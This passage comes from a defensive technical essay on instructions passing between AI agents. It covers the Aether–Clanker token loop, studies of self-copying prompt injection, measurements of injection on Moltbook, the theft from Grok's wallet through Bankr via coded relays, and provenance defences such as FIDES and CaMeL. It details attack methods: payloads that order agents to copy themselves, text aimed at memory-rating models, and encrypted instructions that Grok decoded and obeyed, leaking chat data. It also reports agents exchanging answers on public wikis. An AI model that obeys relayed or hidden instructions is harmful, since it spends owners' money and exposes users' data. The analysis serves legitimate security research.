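Two agents got into such a loop on Farcaster in November 2024, on the night Clanker launched. A user called naaate had asked Aether, an AI agent belonging to an online community called Higher, to think of a token and tag the Clanker bot to create it. The result was LUM, short for Luminous. A user called ting later set off the loop by accident and recorded the times in *Sorry, I set off the AI agents*.

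| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November, 20:43 | Clanker creates its first token |
| 22:10 | Clanker creates LUM at Aether's request |
| In the next three hours | The agents start answering each other and exchange about 71 posts |
| 9 November, 01:10 | PARADOX, the first token of the loop |
| 01:18 to 01:24 | Eight more tokens, including WISDOM and PURPOSE |
| 01:35 to 01:38 | Four more tokens, ending with TREASURY |
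| Afterwards | Three more requests from Aether fail, and Clanker's operators shut it down |

The agents exchanged more than 100 replies. ting suggested that PARADOX might be the first token that one AI had launched through another without a human prompt. Nobody had asked for the token, but people had started the conversation. One user got Aether to recognise that Clanker was also an AI, and ting then shared the two agents' disagreement about collaboration in a new post, which prompted the exchange.

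Each agent answered whoever replied to it, so every answer prompted another. Aether tried several times to end the conversation, but each goodbye was another reply for Clanker to answer. Aether's creator only found out afterwards.

A stopping rule would have had to let an agent leave a message unanswered. The simplest such rule counts consecutive replies between two automated accounts and stops the agent from replying once the count reaches a limit. A limit of 20 would have prevented all 13 tokens, since about 71 posts came before the first token. It would not have affected LUM, which took a single request.

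Ordinary code would have to keep the count across more than one thread. According to ting, Aether had no memory of earlier conversations, and it kept quoting Clanker's replies in new posts. A model that saw only the latest thread could easily have treated a long exchange as a new one. The code would also need a way to tell which accounts were bots.

A limit on actions is a useful backstop because it depends on none of this. If Clanker had made at most two tokens an hour for any account, the agents could have kept talking all night and produced far fewer tokens. Such a limit matters more when the executing agent sends payments, and Aether apparently had access to an agent that did. In a comment under ting's article, Aether offered ting 100 HIGHER tokens as thanks, and when ting accepted, it tagged an account called paybot to send them.

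People were willing to buy tokens of this kind, though the loop's may have been a joke. Haig, in *Clanker Gives Rise To AI Memecoin Boom On Base*, put LUM's peak market value at $56.5 million, while Peaster put it at $80 million. By 14 November, ting had found five duplicates of PARADOX.

Shapira and colleagues later created a loop on purpose. They told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question, and gave them no reason to stop. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens (units of text), but Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

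The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. The agents' owner had shut Flux down after an apparently endless exchange, but a person had been posting every few messages, which prompted more replies. A counter that resets whenever a human posts would have let that exchange continue.

### Prompt Infection

A loop can keep going without any particular message, but an attacker who wants a specific instruction to spread can include a command for each agent to pass it on. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated this in teams of agents in *Prompt Infection* (2024). They credit Cohen, Bitton and Nassi with an earlier worm that spread between different people's AI assistants, for example by email.

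The malicious text in Lee and Tiwari's experiments contained instructions for each agent to drop its current task, do the job assigned to it and repeat the whole text to the next agent. It could also include a shared note to which agents added data along the way. In a data theft, for example, an agent that read web pages picked up the text, a database agent added customer records to the note, and a coding agent wrote a program to send them to the attacker.

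Lee and Tiwari put such text in simulated emails, PDFs and web pages, then gave ordinary requests to teams of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared it with a version that got the first agent to repeat a command to the second but did not ask for further copies. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, this simpler version rarely got past two agents. The self-copying version could go further, though it succeeded about 20% less often than it did when all agents shared the full history.

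When agents shared a history, copying sometimes made the attack less effective. In data theft with larger teams, the version without copying did 8.48% better on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest this is probably because reproducing the text gave each agent another chance to make a mistake.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the attack, but when it did comply, it copied the text more accurately and was more likely to carry out the malicious task. A more capable model can therefore spread an attack more effectively once infected, even if it is harder to infect.

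Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. At the start, they replaced one agent's standing instructions. The new instructions reached everyone by turn 4.7 in the town of 10 and by about turn 10.7 in the town of 50. Reaching five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, because each newly infected agent could infect others.

The self-copying instruction spread this well only when it also manipulated the agents' memories. Each agent retrieved its three top-ranked memories, and the ranking depended partly on how a language model rated each memory's importance. GPT-4o rated the plain instruction 1.94 out of 10, so agents retrieved higher-rated memories instead, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a line addressed to the rating model, the rating rose to 10.

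As a defence, Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, but this alone lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. Combining the names with a special symbol that separated agents' text from users' text stopped every attack. However, they wrote those attacks by hand and warned that automatically generated ones might get through.

### The spreading condition

A self-copying instruction spreads if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other. Epidemiologists call this average R. For posts on a platform,

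R = contacts × chance of reading × chance of complying and reposting.

Contacts are the agents that could come across an infected agent's post. The instruction tends to spread when R is above 1 and die out when R is below 1. In Lee and Tiwari's towns, the memory ranking controlled the chance of reading.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives realistic values for part of the formula. Its default setup tells agents to check the site every 30 minutes and fetch the 15 newest posts. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* estimated that a new post stayed visible for roughly five to ten minutes, and sometimes for less than one. If a post stays visible for five minutes, an agent that checks every 30 minutes has a one-in-six chance of seeing it. Suppose 1,000 agents are active and each infected agent reposts the instruction once.

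| Share of readers that comply and repost | R | Expected result of one starting post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1,000 × 1/6 × 0.003 = 0.5 | One infected agent on average from the original post and all its copies |
| 1.2% | 1,000 × 1/6 × 0.012 = 2 | Two infected agents, then four, then eight, until few uninfected agents remain |

In this example, R passes 1 when 0.6% of readers comply. The instruction could spread even if 99% of readers ignored it, because a post on a public feed reaches so many readers.

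R is an average, so a spreading instruction can still fail early by chance. If R is 2 and the number of new infections per agent follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent random events), a single starting post has about a 20% chance of dying out, though the attacker could then post again.

Other effects would lower R as the copies multiplied. Copies would push each other out of the 15 newest posts, and many readers would already be infected. Moltbook also suspends accounts that repost identical text, for 24 hours the first time and a week after that. An agent could avoid suspension by rewording the instruction, but might lose part of it.

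An attack can do harm without spreading. Each Grok transfer needed one posting agent and one executing agent, and no copying. An executing agent that publishes nothing adds nothing to R, however much money it moves. A longer chain appeals to a thief mainly because it adds effective writers.

### How readily newer models pass instructions on

Recent laboratory studies have mostly tested whether agents comply. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them standing instructions to spread an idea, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI. They had a language model rewrite these instructions over several generations, guided by the versions that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

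The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, though Haiku agents did take up the cause of whales. When the first agent could message only one colleague, who could message the rest, the ideas usually failed to spread from that colleague to the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues had developed the ideas in a team where the first agent could message everyone, so ideas developed for longer chains might do better.

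The study also tested a chain of agents that met briefly and lost their context between sessions. They kept some files, including SOUL.md, which the software loaded into their standing instructions. According to Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, 88% of attempts to pass on the text used this file, and 55% of those attempts infected the next agent. GPT-5.4 was as vulnerable as Haiku in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own file, deleted it and warned the other agent.

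A short warning in the agents' standing instructions nearly stopped the spread. Xakep reported that the researchers spent 15 rounds trying to defeat the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of more than 150 variants infected more than one agent in the chain. This is encouraging because operators can easily add such a warning. The warning would have done little for Grok, though, because a request to decode a puzzle doesn't look like an idea designed to spread.

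Papadopoulos and colleagues called the risk "real but currently limited". Other demonstrations support the view that it is real. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested self-copying attacks on agents running five models, and noted that ordinary messages on real channels would compete with the malicious text for an agent's attention. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal system GPT-Red had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, according to Cross (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulated tools and planned to train future models to resist such text.

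### Who could write to Moltbook

Only AI agents are supposed to post on Moltbook, but Zenity Labs found that an owner could simply give an agent the exact wording to publish. In the site's first days, people could also post without an agent. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how anyone could register accounts in bulk and post with a short script, because the site did not check whether an AI was involved. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners.

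A database error also let anyone on the internet edit existing posts. Moltbook fixed this on 1 February 2026, after Wiz reported it. Until then, an attacker could have put an instruction into a popular agent's post without influencing the agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says that agents must solve a CAPTCHA before posting. This may stop simple scripts, but it doesn't stop an owner from dictating a post to an agent.

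### How many posts carried instructions

Estimates of how much Moltbook content contains prompt injections range from about 0.1% to 10%. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, covers the first three days. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analyses nine days of posts and comments. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* gives a higher figure from data collected later.

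| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simula's risk assessment | 506 prompt injection attacks, compared with 19,802 posts | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, attack detector | About 590 prompt injections in 483,065 posts and comments | 0.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, separate security scan | 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents in the same material | 1.1% |
| *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Items flagged as injection attempts | 10.07% |

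Much of the difference probably comes from definitions. Zhang and colleagues alone got two figures, one almost nine times the other, by searching for different patterns. One of their examples of prompt injection is a post that described a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and included code to exploit it. Another agent could have run the code, but the post seems closer to a bug report than to an instruction disguised as something else.

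Using a broader measure, Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found language that might prompt an action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. A post counted if it contained even one word such as "use", "run" or "should", so the figure includes ordinary advice and is weak evidence of how common attacks are.

The requests in flagged posts were often modest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* lists upvoting posts, following accounts and making API calls among the examples from the first three days. An upvote does little harm by itself, but it can lead more agents to see the same post.

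Attack posts averaged six times the score of other posts in Zhang and colleagues' data, but the scores are hard to trust. One attack post had 730,718 upvotes, although the data contained only 27,269 agents. Automated voting or the flaw in the voting system may explain the difference.

### How often agents acted on them

Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, such as warnings or reports. Another 17% treated the attack as an interesting topic for discussion. These figures leave out agents that ignored a post or obeyed it without replying. Manik and Wang found that posts with instructions drew more cautionary replies than other posts, but they couldn't tell whether any agent had carried out an instruction.

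To measure whether posts led to action, Zenity Labs published some about a supposed network for coordinating agents and included a harmless link to a page it controlled. In less than a week, the page received requests from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. In the team's own tests, agents running models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus mostly ignored crude prompt injections, while posts that told a story and ended with an open question worked better.

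The researchers counted successes but couldn't calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts. Opening a link is also a small step for an agent that can browse the web, and many of the agents that did so might have refused to send money. The researchers reached these agents by publishing many posts from several accounts, so the result didn't depend on agents copying anything. An attacker with enough accounts can reach a large audience even when R is close to zero.

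Long conversations like Aether and Clanker's were rare. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments responded directly to a post and that no thread went more than four levels deep. Moltbook had a different kind of loop, in which agents fetched the same popular posts at each check and commented again. Zenity Labs thinks this explains why some posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments.

### Spread outside the laboratory

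No published report appears to confirm that a malicious instruction has copied itself from agent to agent on a live platform. The closest evidence comes from Zenity Labs' field test, in which other agents published variations of the researchers' posts. The company links to three examples but gives no total, and some owners may have told their agents to publish these variations.

The same text can appear under many agent names without an infection. Zhang and colleagues found an identical instruction for creating a token 2,411 times under 136 agent names, but attributed all the posts to a single operation. Agents can also share text without an attacker. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that OpenAI's agents exchanged answers on public wikis in May and June 2026.

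To confirm an infection, an investigator would need to find copies posted by agents with different owners, then check each agent's logs to see whether it had read another copy before posting its own. The public Moltbook archive contains posts and comments, but the logs of what each agent read are on machines belonging to thousands of owners.

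## Why blocking one account or one encoding is a weak control

An operator that loses money through a relay chain can rarely see the posting agent's logs, but it can set its own bot to ignore that agent. Bankr did this after the first transfer from Grok's wallet. The block was a sensible emergency measure, but it left many other routes open and later disappeared, apparently without anyone at Bankr noticing.

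### The history of Bankr's block

About three and a quarter hours after the Grok post that moved the money on 7 March 2025, Bankr's founder announced that Bankr would stop responding to Grok "to safeguard Grok's future clanker fees", meaning Grok's share of the trading fees. The interval comes from the IDs of the posts in Peaster's links, since X builds the time of posting into each ID. According to CoinGlass, the founder also told reporters that the wallet would soon be worth a million dollars, so Bankr knew how much money the block was protecting.

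Despite the block, anyone at xAI with Grok's password could still have moved the fees. CoinGlass reported that people could also manage a Bankr wallet by logging in to Bankr's website with their X credentials.

People could also keep using Grok to name tokens by asking it for a name, then posting the launch order from their own account. It isn't clear how many of the tokens that followed DRB came after the block. Most probably came before it, since CoinGlass gave those launches as a reason for the block.

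Sometime in the next fourteen months, Bankr rewrote its agent. CryptoSlate reported that, according to the founder, the earlier version had a hardcoded block (a rule written directly into the program) that the rewrite did not include. The date of the rewrite isn't public, so the gap may have been open for days or for most of a year before an attacker used it on 4 May 2026. Bankr then added what the founder called a stronger block on Grok's account, without explaining what made it stronger.

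The founder's explanation of the block also changed. In 2025, the aim was to protect one wallet. In 2026, the founder said the old block was meant to stop prompt injections from passing between language models. Blocking a single account could achieve only a small part of that much broader aim.

### Other accounts and other triggers

Other assistants' posts couldn't have spent Grok's money, but most thieves would be just as willing to steal from another assistant whose account has a wallet. Grok's is unlikely to be the only one, since Bankr creates wallets automatically and publishes instructions for running posting agents on X. Bankr's block on Grok didn't protect the owners of those agents.

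A trigger is whatever causes an executing agent to start work, such as a mention, a reply in a thread it follows or a message in another app. Reports differ on which triggers the 2025 block covered. ForkLog's headline, *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, refers only to token creation. The founder's announcement covered every response to Grok, while CryptoSlate's later report refers only to replies.

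A rule that ignores Grok's replies might still let through a new post from Grok outside any thread. The switch that Bankr offers account owners may have the same gap, since CryptoSlate describes it as turning off actions triggered by replies on X. The gap would be small for Grok, which mostly posts replies, but it could be larger for an assistant that also publishes its own posts.

A block on X also has no effect on other platforms. When X briefly suspended Bankr's own account in October 2025, Bankr's founder told customers to use its private terminal, the Base App, Farcaster or the messaging network XMTP instead, according to The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash*. The suspension closed every route through X, far more than Bankr's block on Grok did, but customers still had four other ways to reach the agent. A stranger can't post in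 someone else's private terminal, but Farcaster is a public network where assistants such as Aether reply to anyone.

### Why nobody can list every encoding

A developer could block an encoding instead of an account, and after May 2026 the obvious one to block was Morse code. xAI would have had to run this filter, because Grok's reply was already in plain English when Bankr's bot read it.

Morse code is one of many possible disguises. BeInCrypto reported that researchers had also seen attackers frame requests as games and use base64, which represents data as letters and digits. A developer could block both, but an assistant like Grok can also read dozens of languages and many ciphers, and a person can make up a new code and explain it in the same message.

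Encryption makes a complete list impossible in practice. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) described an attack that used a web page containing an encrypted instruction and the means to decrypt it. When someone asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok ran code to decrypt the instruction, then followed it and leaked the user's chat data. A text-only filter can't interpret an encrypted passage. It can't match a known pattern either, because the same sentence looks different under every key. With a common 128-bit key, one sentence has up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ encrypted forms.

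Adversa AI told xAI about the problem in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. The demonstration, which used a web page and private chats, showed that Grok can decode and obey text that a filter cannot read. It did not test whether Grok's account on X would decrypt a payment order and post it.

xAI could prevent this by refusing to let Grok decode anything. But many people ask an assistant to decode things for harmless reasons, and the rule would not cover orders that nobody had disguised. The first transfer from Grok's wallet apparently involved no code, only a post and perhaps some text in an image.

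Filters and similar defences do badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares the usual approach to putting a guardrail beside a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

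### Counting the routes

Suppose 20 accounts could relay an order to an executing agent. An attacker could disguise the order in any of 10 encodings, and any of 3 triggers could start the action. Each combination of account, encoding and trigger is a separate route, so there are

20 × 10 × 3 = 600 routes.

| What the developer blocks | Routes removed | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 1 × 10 × 3 = 30 | 570 |
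| One encoding | 20 × 1 × 3 = 60 | 540 |
| One trigger | 20 × 10 × 1 = 200 | 400 |
| One account and one encoding | 30 + 60 − 3 = 87 | 513 |

The last row subtracts 3 because three of the routes use both the blocked account and the blocked encoding, and would otherwise count twice.

The numbers are made up, but the pattern holds for any others. Blocking one of 20 accounts removes a twentieth of the routes and blocking one of 3 triggers removes a third, so a developer removes the largest share by blocking something that has few alternatives. The gain may not last, because one new assistant joining the platform adds 30 routes and cancels out the block on the old one.

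Losing 30 of 600 routes may hardly matter to an attacker who can keep trying. If each route independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries all 600 has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once. With 570 routes, the chance is 99.7%.

This argument assumes that all routes work equally well, take the attacker the same effort and lead to the same amount of money. Real routes differ, and in Bankr's case the differences made the block more effective. Suppose Grok's wallet held $174,000 and the other 19 accounts had $1,000 each. Blocking Grok would remove 5% of the routes but protect about 90% of the money.

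Blocking Grok also makes an attack take more effort, because Grok answers almost any subscriber who tags it and so is an unusually convenient relay. An attacker who had to find a different assistant, check that it had a wallet and learn how to influence it might give up. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much safer a block makes a system at first, but a better guide to what happens later, when attackers have had time to look for other routes.

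### Default permit and default deny

Bankr's bot accepted orders from every account except Grok's. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), by Marcus Ranum, a security engineer who wrote an early firewall, calls this kind of policy "default permit" and lists it first. In Ranum's example, network managers on the early internet turned off three risky services and let everything else in. Whenever someone found a weakness in another service, the managers had to decide whether to turn that off too, ideally before an attacker exploited it.

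Ranum called listing known threats "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He cited estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month. He argued that it would be much less work to list the 30 programs and stop everything else from running. This is "default deny", in which a system refuses anything that isn't on its allowlist.

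Ranum had also tried this approach on a bank's website. The bank wanted to divert known attacks to a dead end, but he persuaded it to divert every request that did not match a complete list of valid addresses. He reported that the site had held up well. One site described by its own consultant is thin evidence, but the argument is stronger than the example because it depends only on the list of valid requests being shorter and more stable than the list of attacks.

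For a payment bot, the list of what to allow isn't obviously short. Bankr wants new customers, and many of them arrive by posting an order. Ranum imagined an executive objecting that a large company's network was too complicated to list, and replied that a chief technology officer should know what was running on it. That answer wouldn't help Bankr much, since it can't know in advance who its next customers will be.

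But Bankr wouldn't have to write the list itself. It could let anyone receive money through a post, but let an account spend money that way only after its owner had logged in and turned the feature on. Nobody at xAI appears to have done anything like that for Grok's wallet, so Grok's posts couldn't have triggered spending from it, even if nobody at Bankr had thought about Grok. If 2 of the 20 accounts in the counting example had turned the feature on, 60 routes would remain, and a new assistant would add none until its owner turned it on too.

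Default deny would require each customer to log in once before their first payment. Ranum wrote that default deny is "not that much harder" than default permit, which may be optimistic for a company whose main attraction is convenience. Still, one login seems a small requirement for an account that can then send money.

A list of approved senders would not solve the problem of authority. If xAI had logged in and turned on payments, any stranger who could prompt Grok could again have reached the wallet. The list protects money only if it excludes accounts that publish other people's words. Bankr could ask owners whether their account does this when they turn payments on, and use X's labels for automated accounts to help check the answers.

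An allowlist can also fail because of how a developer fills it in. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software denies typed commands by default and accepts them only from authorised senders. But if a channel's allowlist is empty or contains an asterisk, the commands are effectively open to everyone. A developer who has forgotten to add any names may wrongly think that nobody can use the commands.

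OpenClaw's list of authorised senders doesn't by itself control everything the model reads, because text from someone who isn't on the list can reach the model when an authorised sender quotes it. The documentation treats this as a reason to tighten the settings, and counts it as a security breach only if it leads to something worse. An attacker might therefore influence the agent by getting an authorised person to quote a message, without giving the agent a command.

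### A rule that nothing else depends on

When Bankr's rewrite dropped the block, the bot kept working and answered one more account than before. Customers had no reason to complain, and the money stayed in Grok's wallet until someone took advantage of the missing block to take it.

Losing an allowlist is much more noticeable. If a rewrite dropped the list of accounts allowed to spend, no payments would go through and customers would complain within minutes. This assumes the software treats a missing list as permission for nobody. If it treats an empty list as permission for everybody, as OpenClaw does for its commands, the loss could go unnoticed too.

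Attackers may also have been in a better position than Bankr to notice that the block was missing. Bankr's bot replies in public, so anyone watching could have seen it answer Grok again. Bankr's developers would have had to look for the change or remember a rule written the year before.

Besides the block, Grok's account lost another barrier, Bankr's 5-million-token rule, which restricted only token launches. According to CoinGlass, someone from Bankr's community got Grok past the rule for the DRB launch by sending its wallet the missing tokens. By mid-March 2025, Bankr had dropped the rule. Bankr removed this barrier deliberately, but a developer relying on it to limit what Grok's account could do would still have had to notice the change.

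Software updates can remove protection even from products designed with much more caution. Coldcard is a small device that keeps the keys to a bitcoin wallet offline. Fortune (2026) reported in August that thieves had moved about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, out of wallets with a weakness that dated from a 2021 software update. The comparison is loose, because the fault was in the device's own process and didn't involve a list of blocked accounts. But people went on trusting the device for the roughly five years between the update and the theft.

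A regression test would make a block like Bankr's much more reliable. This kind of test runs automatically whenever developers change a program and checks that what used to work still does. Bankr's test could give the bot a made-up post with Grok's account ID and a payment order, and stop the release if the bot prepared a transaction. It should also check that the same order succeeds when it comes from an approved test account, because otherwise a broken bot that ignored everybody would pass.

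The test has to examine the finished bot from the outside, by giving it a post and checking whether money is sent. Developers often delete tests for individual pieces of code when they replace that code, but a test of the whole bot still works after a complete rewrite. The test should also include a note about the theft that led to it, so that a developer who finds it inconvenient knows why it is there.

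Developers could test all 600 combinations from the counting example in the same way, which would reveal a rule that covered replies but missed new posts. If ordinary code enforces the rule by comparing account IDs, it should give the same result every time, so one run per combination is enough. If a language model decides whether to obey the rule, the result can vary, so they would need to repeat each test many times.

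A regression test would very likely have caught the gap in May 2026, because Bankr already knew about Grok. But no test can include an account or encoding that nobody has thought of, so regression tests help keep old patches in place without reducing the need for new ones. Ranum called finding a hole, fixing it and then waiting for the next one "penetrate and patch". Both versions of Bankr's block fit that description, since each came after a theft.

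Bankr could also move the rule from the agent to the service that signs transactions. Developers are likely to rewrite an agent often as language models change, and those rewrites wouldn't remove a rule kept in the signing service. Someone would still have to test the rule when that service changed.

### The case for the block

Bankr needed a control it could deploy that afternoon. X supplies the author's ID with every post, so ignoring one account takes a single comparison in the code. Changing every customer's permissions would have taken much longer, and fees from DRB trading were quickly accumulating in Grok's wallet.

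The block also closed the only relay known to have been exploited, and no report describes another theft through Grok while the block was in place. That lack of reports is stronger evidence than it would be for most security measures, because transfers from Grok's wallet are on a public blockchain, DRB's holders had good reason to watch the wallet, and the trading fees accumulating there made it worth attacking.

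This record is limited because nobody outside Bankr knows when the rewrite removed the block. The block may have protected the wallet for a year or for only a few months, and few people may have tried to get past it in that time. The compromise of 14 wallets in May 2026 is only weak evidence against the stricter block. Published reports connected it to Grok, but the connection goes back to an automated reply by Bankr's own bot. Yu Xian quoted that reply in a post that The Merkle reproduced.

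Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a blog post about Ranum's essay, accepts denylists as an aid for quick fixes but rejects them as the main defence. Bankr's block started as a quick fix. As far as the published accounts show, it then became the main defence against strangers' posts for a wallet whose balance kept growing.

Bankr was right to block Grok in March 2025 and again in May 2026, but the block should supplement controls that work without it, such as limits on spending and recipients. With the $500 daily limit that Bankr now sets by default, the same gap in the code would have cost Grok's wallet at most $500 a day until somebody noticed.

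## Carrying the origin of an instruction along the chain

A developer can block a route only after learning about it. An executing agent can instead decide whether to follow an order by checking its provenance, the record of where the text came from and who influenced it. If strangers helped shape the order, the agent refuses to spend the owner's money on it, regardless of which assistant posted it or how the attacker disguised it.

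### The low-water-mark rule

In 1977, Kenneth Biba described a rule of this kind for government computers, where unreliable data could corrupt important files. Every program and file has an integrity level. A program that reads something below its own level drops to that level, and from then on it can change only files at the new level or lower. If L is the program's level and I is the level of what it reads, the program continues at level

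min(L, I).

An output can therefore rank no higher than the least trusted input that shaped it.

Two levels are enough for Grok's wallet. Text is "public" if strangers could have influenced it, and "owner" if only xAI, as the account's owner, could have. A transfer requires "owner". Under this rule, the May 2026 attack would have gone as follows:

| Step | Level afterwards |
|---|---|
| Grok starts with xAI's standing instructions | Owner |
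| Grok reads a stranger's post | Public |
| Grok decodes the message and replies | Public |
| Bankr's bot reads the reply | Public |
| The bot prepares a transfer, which requires "owner" | The bot refuses |

The result doesn't depend on the wording, so it would be the same for Morse code, an encrypted web page or plain English. Extra relays wouldn't help the attacker either, because the level at the end of a chain is the minimum of all the levels along it, and another agent can't raise it. The rule would also have stopped the transfer in March 2025, before anyone at Bankr had a reason to think about Grok.

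Biba also described a looser policy, in which a program can read anything without its level dropping, and its programmer is responsible for checking what it reads. Bankr's bot in effect applied this policy to Grok, leaving xAI responsible for checking what Grok read.

Under the stricter rule, an agent halfway through a list of payments might read one public post and then be unable to make the rest. Stony Brook University Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* calls this self-revocation and describes software that stops a program from opening a less trusted file when doing so would cause it, so that the program fails early. A posting agent can recover its trust level by starting each reply with a clean context, but the level drops again if the agent reads a memory file that strangers have influenced.

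### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

The rule is more restrictive with language models because nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context influenced its answer. The cautious choice is to give the answer the lowest trust level of anything in the context, but then one web search could bar an agent from every sensitive action. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, ease this restriction by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

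In Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this plan can't depend on anything the agent looks up later. Untrusted text goes into variables, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing their contents. If a step requires reading the text, a second, quarantined model does it. Each value also carries a record of its origin and of who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks this record. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantee is only as good as these individually written policies.

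Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced FIDES, which is more flexible. Its planner may look inside a variable, but doing so lowers the planner's level and limits what it can do next. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The assistant fetches the emails and stores them in a variable.
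2. The quarantined model reads them and answers only yes or no to whether there is a request.
3. The planner sees that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

A malicious email could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but it couldn't get the planner to send money. A developer can also set different requirements for different parts of an action. For a payment, the amount and recipient could require "owner" while the note could allow "public".

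Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Against an ordinary GPT-4o agent with no defence, 152 attack attempts succeeded. None succeeded once FIDES enforced its rules, though AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes, which Costa and colleagues discounted after inspecting them. When FIDES hid the text but did not enforce the rules, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could still choose to read the hidden text.

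The cost shows up in how many tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84% without a defense to 50% with FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, put the loss for FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30%, which is less than GPT-4o lost in banking and Slack. Stronger models do better with FIDES. OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, and a current model would probably do better still.

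However, even a better model can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and Costa and colleagues count FIDES' failures on these as intended. The right next step depended on what the agent read in 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. For a bot that takes orders from posts, the next step nearly always depends on what it reads.

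Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to the defences, because careful operators don't let an undefended agent take consequential actions without a person's approval. They counted only the tasks an agent finished without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, reached 59.1% by giving the planning model the rules, so that it could avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily.

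Prudentia was also tested on simulated copies of Reddit and the coding site GitLab, with attacks hidden in users' posts. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the tasks were only to upvote a post or comment on it, which the agent could do without reading what the post said.

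Labels can also be wrong from the start. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if a transaction looks suspicious. FIDES labeled the transaction amounts as trusted and the descriptions as untrusted. GPT-4o changed the password based on a large amount, without reading the description, and FIDES's rules allowed it. But the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the password change in a real account. Bankr seems to have made a similar mistake in treating a membership card in Grok's wallet as a sign of what the owner wanted.

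*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) found that FIDES-style tracking misses many of the less direct ways text can influence an action, such as through something the agent stored earlier. On the paper's own benchmark, its tool NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a combined measure of false alarms and misses, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. NeuroTaint examines an agent's records after the agent has acted, so it couldn't stop a payment.

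The most serious gap for a relay chain is that CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's message. If Bankr's developers installed either system and counted each post that mentions the bot as a user's message, Grok's reply would start with the highest trust label and the transfer would go through. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same fault between agents that each used CaMeL. To close this gap, a post has to carry its label with it when it reaches the next agent.

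### Labels between different operators

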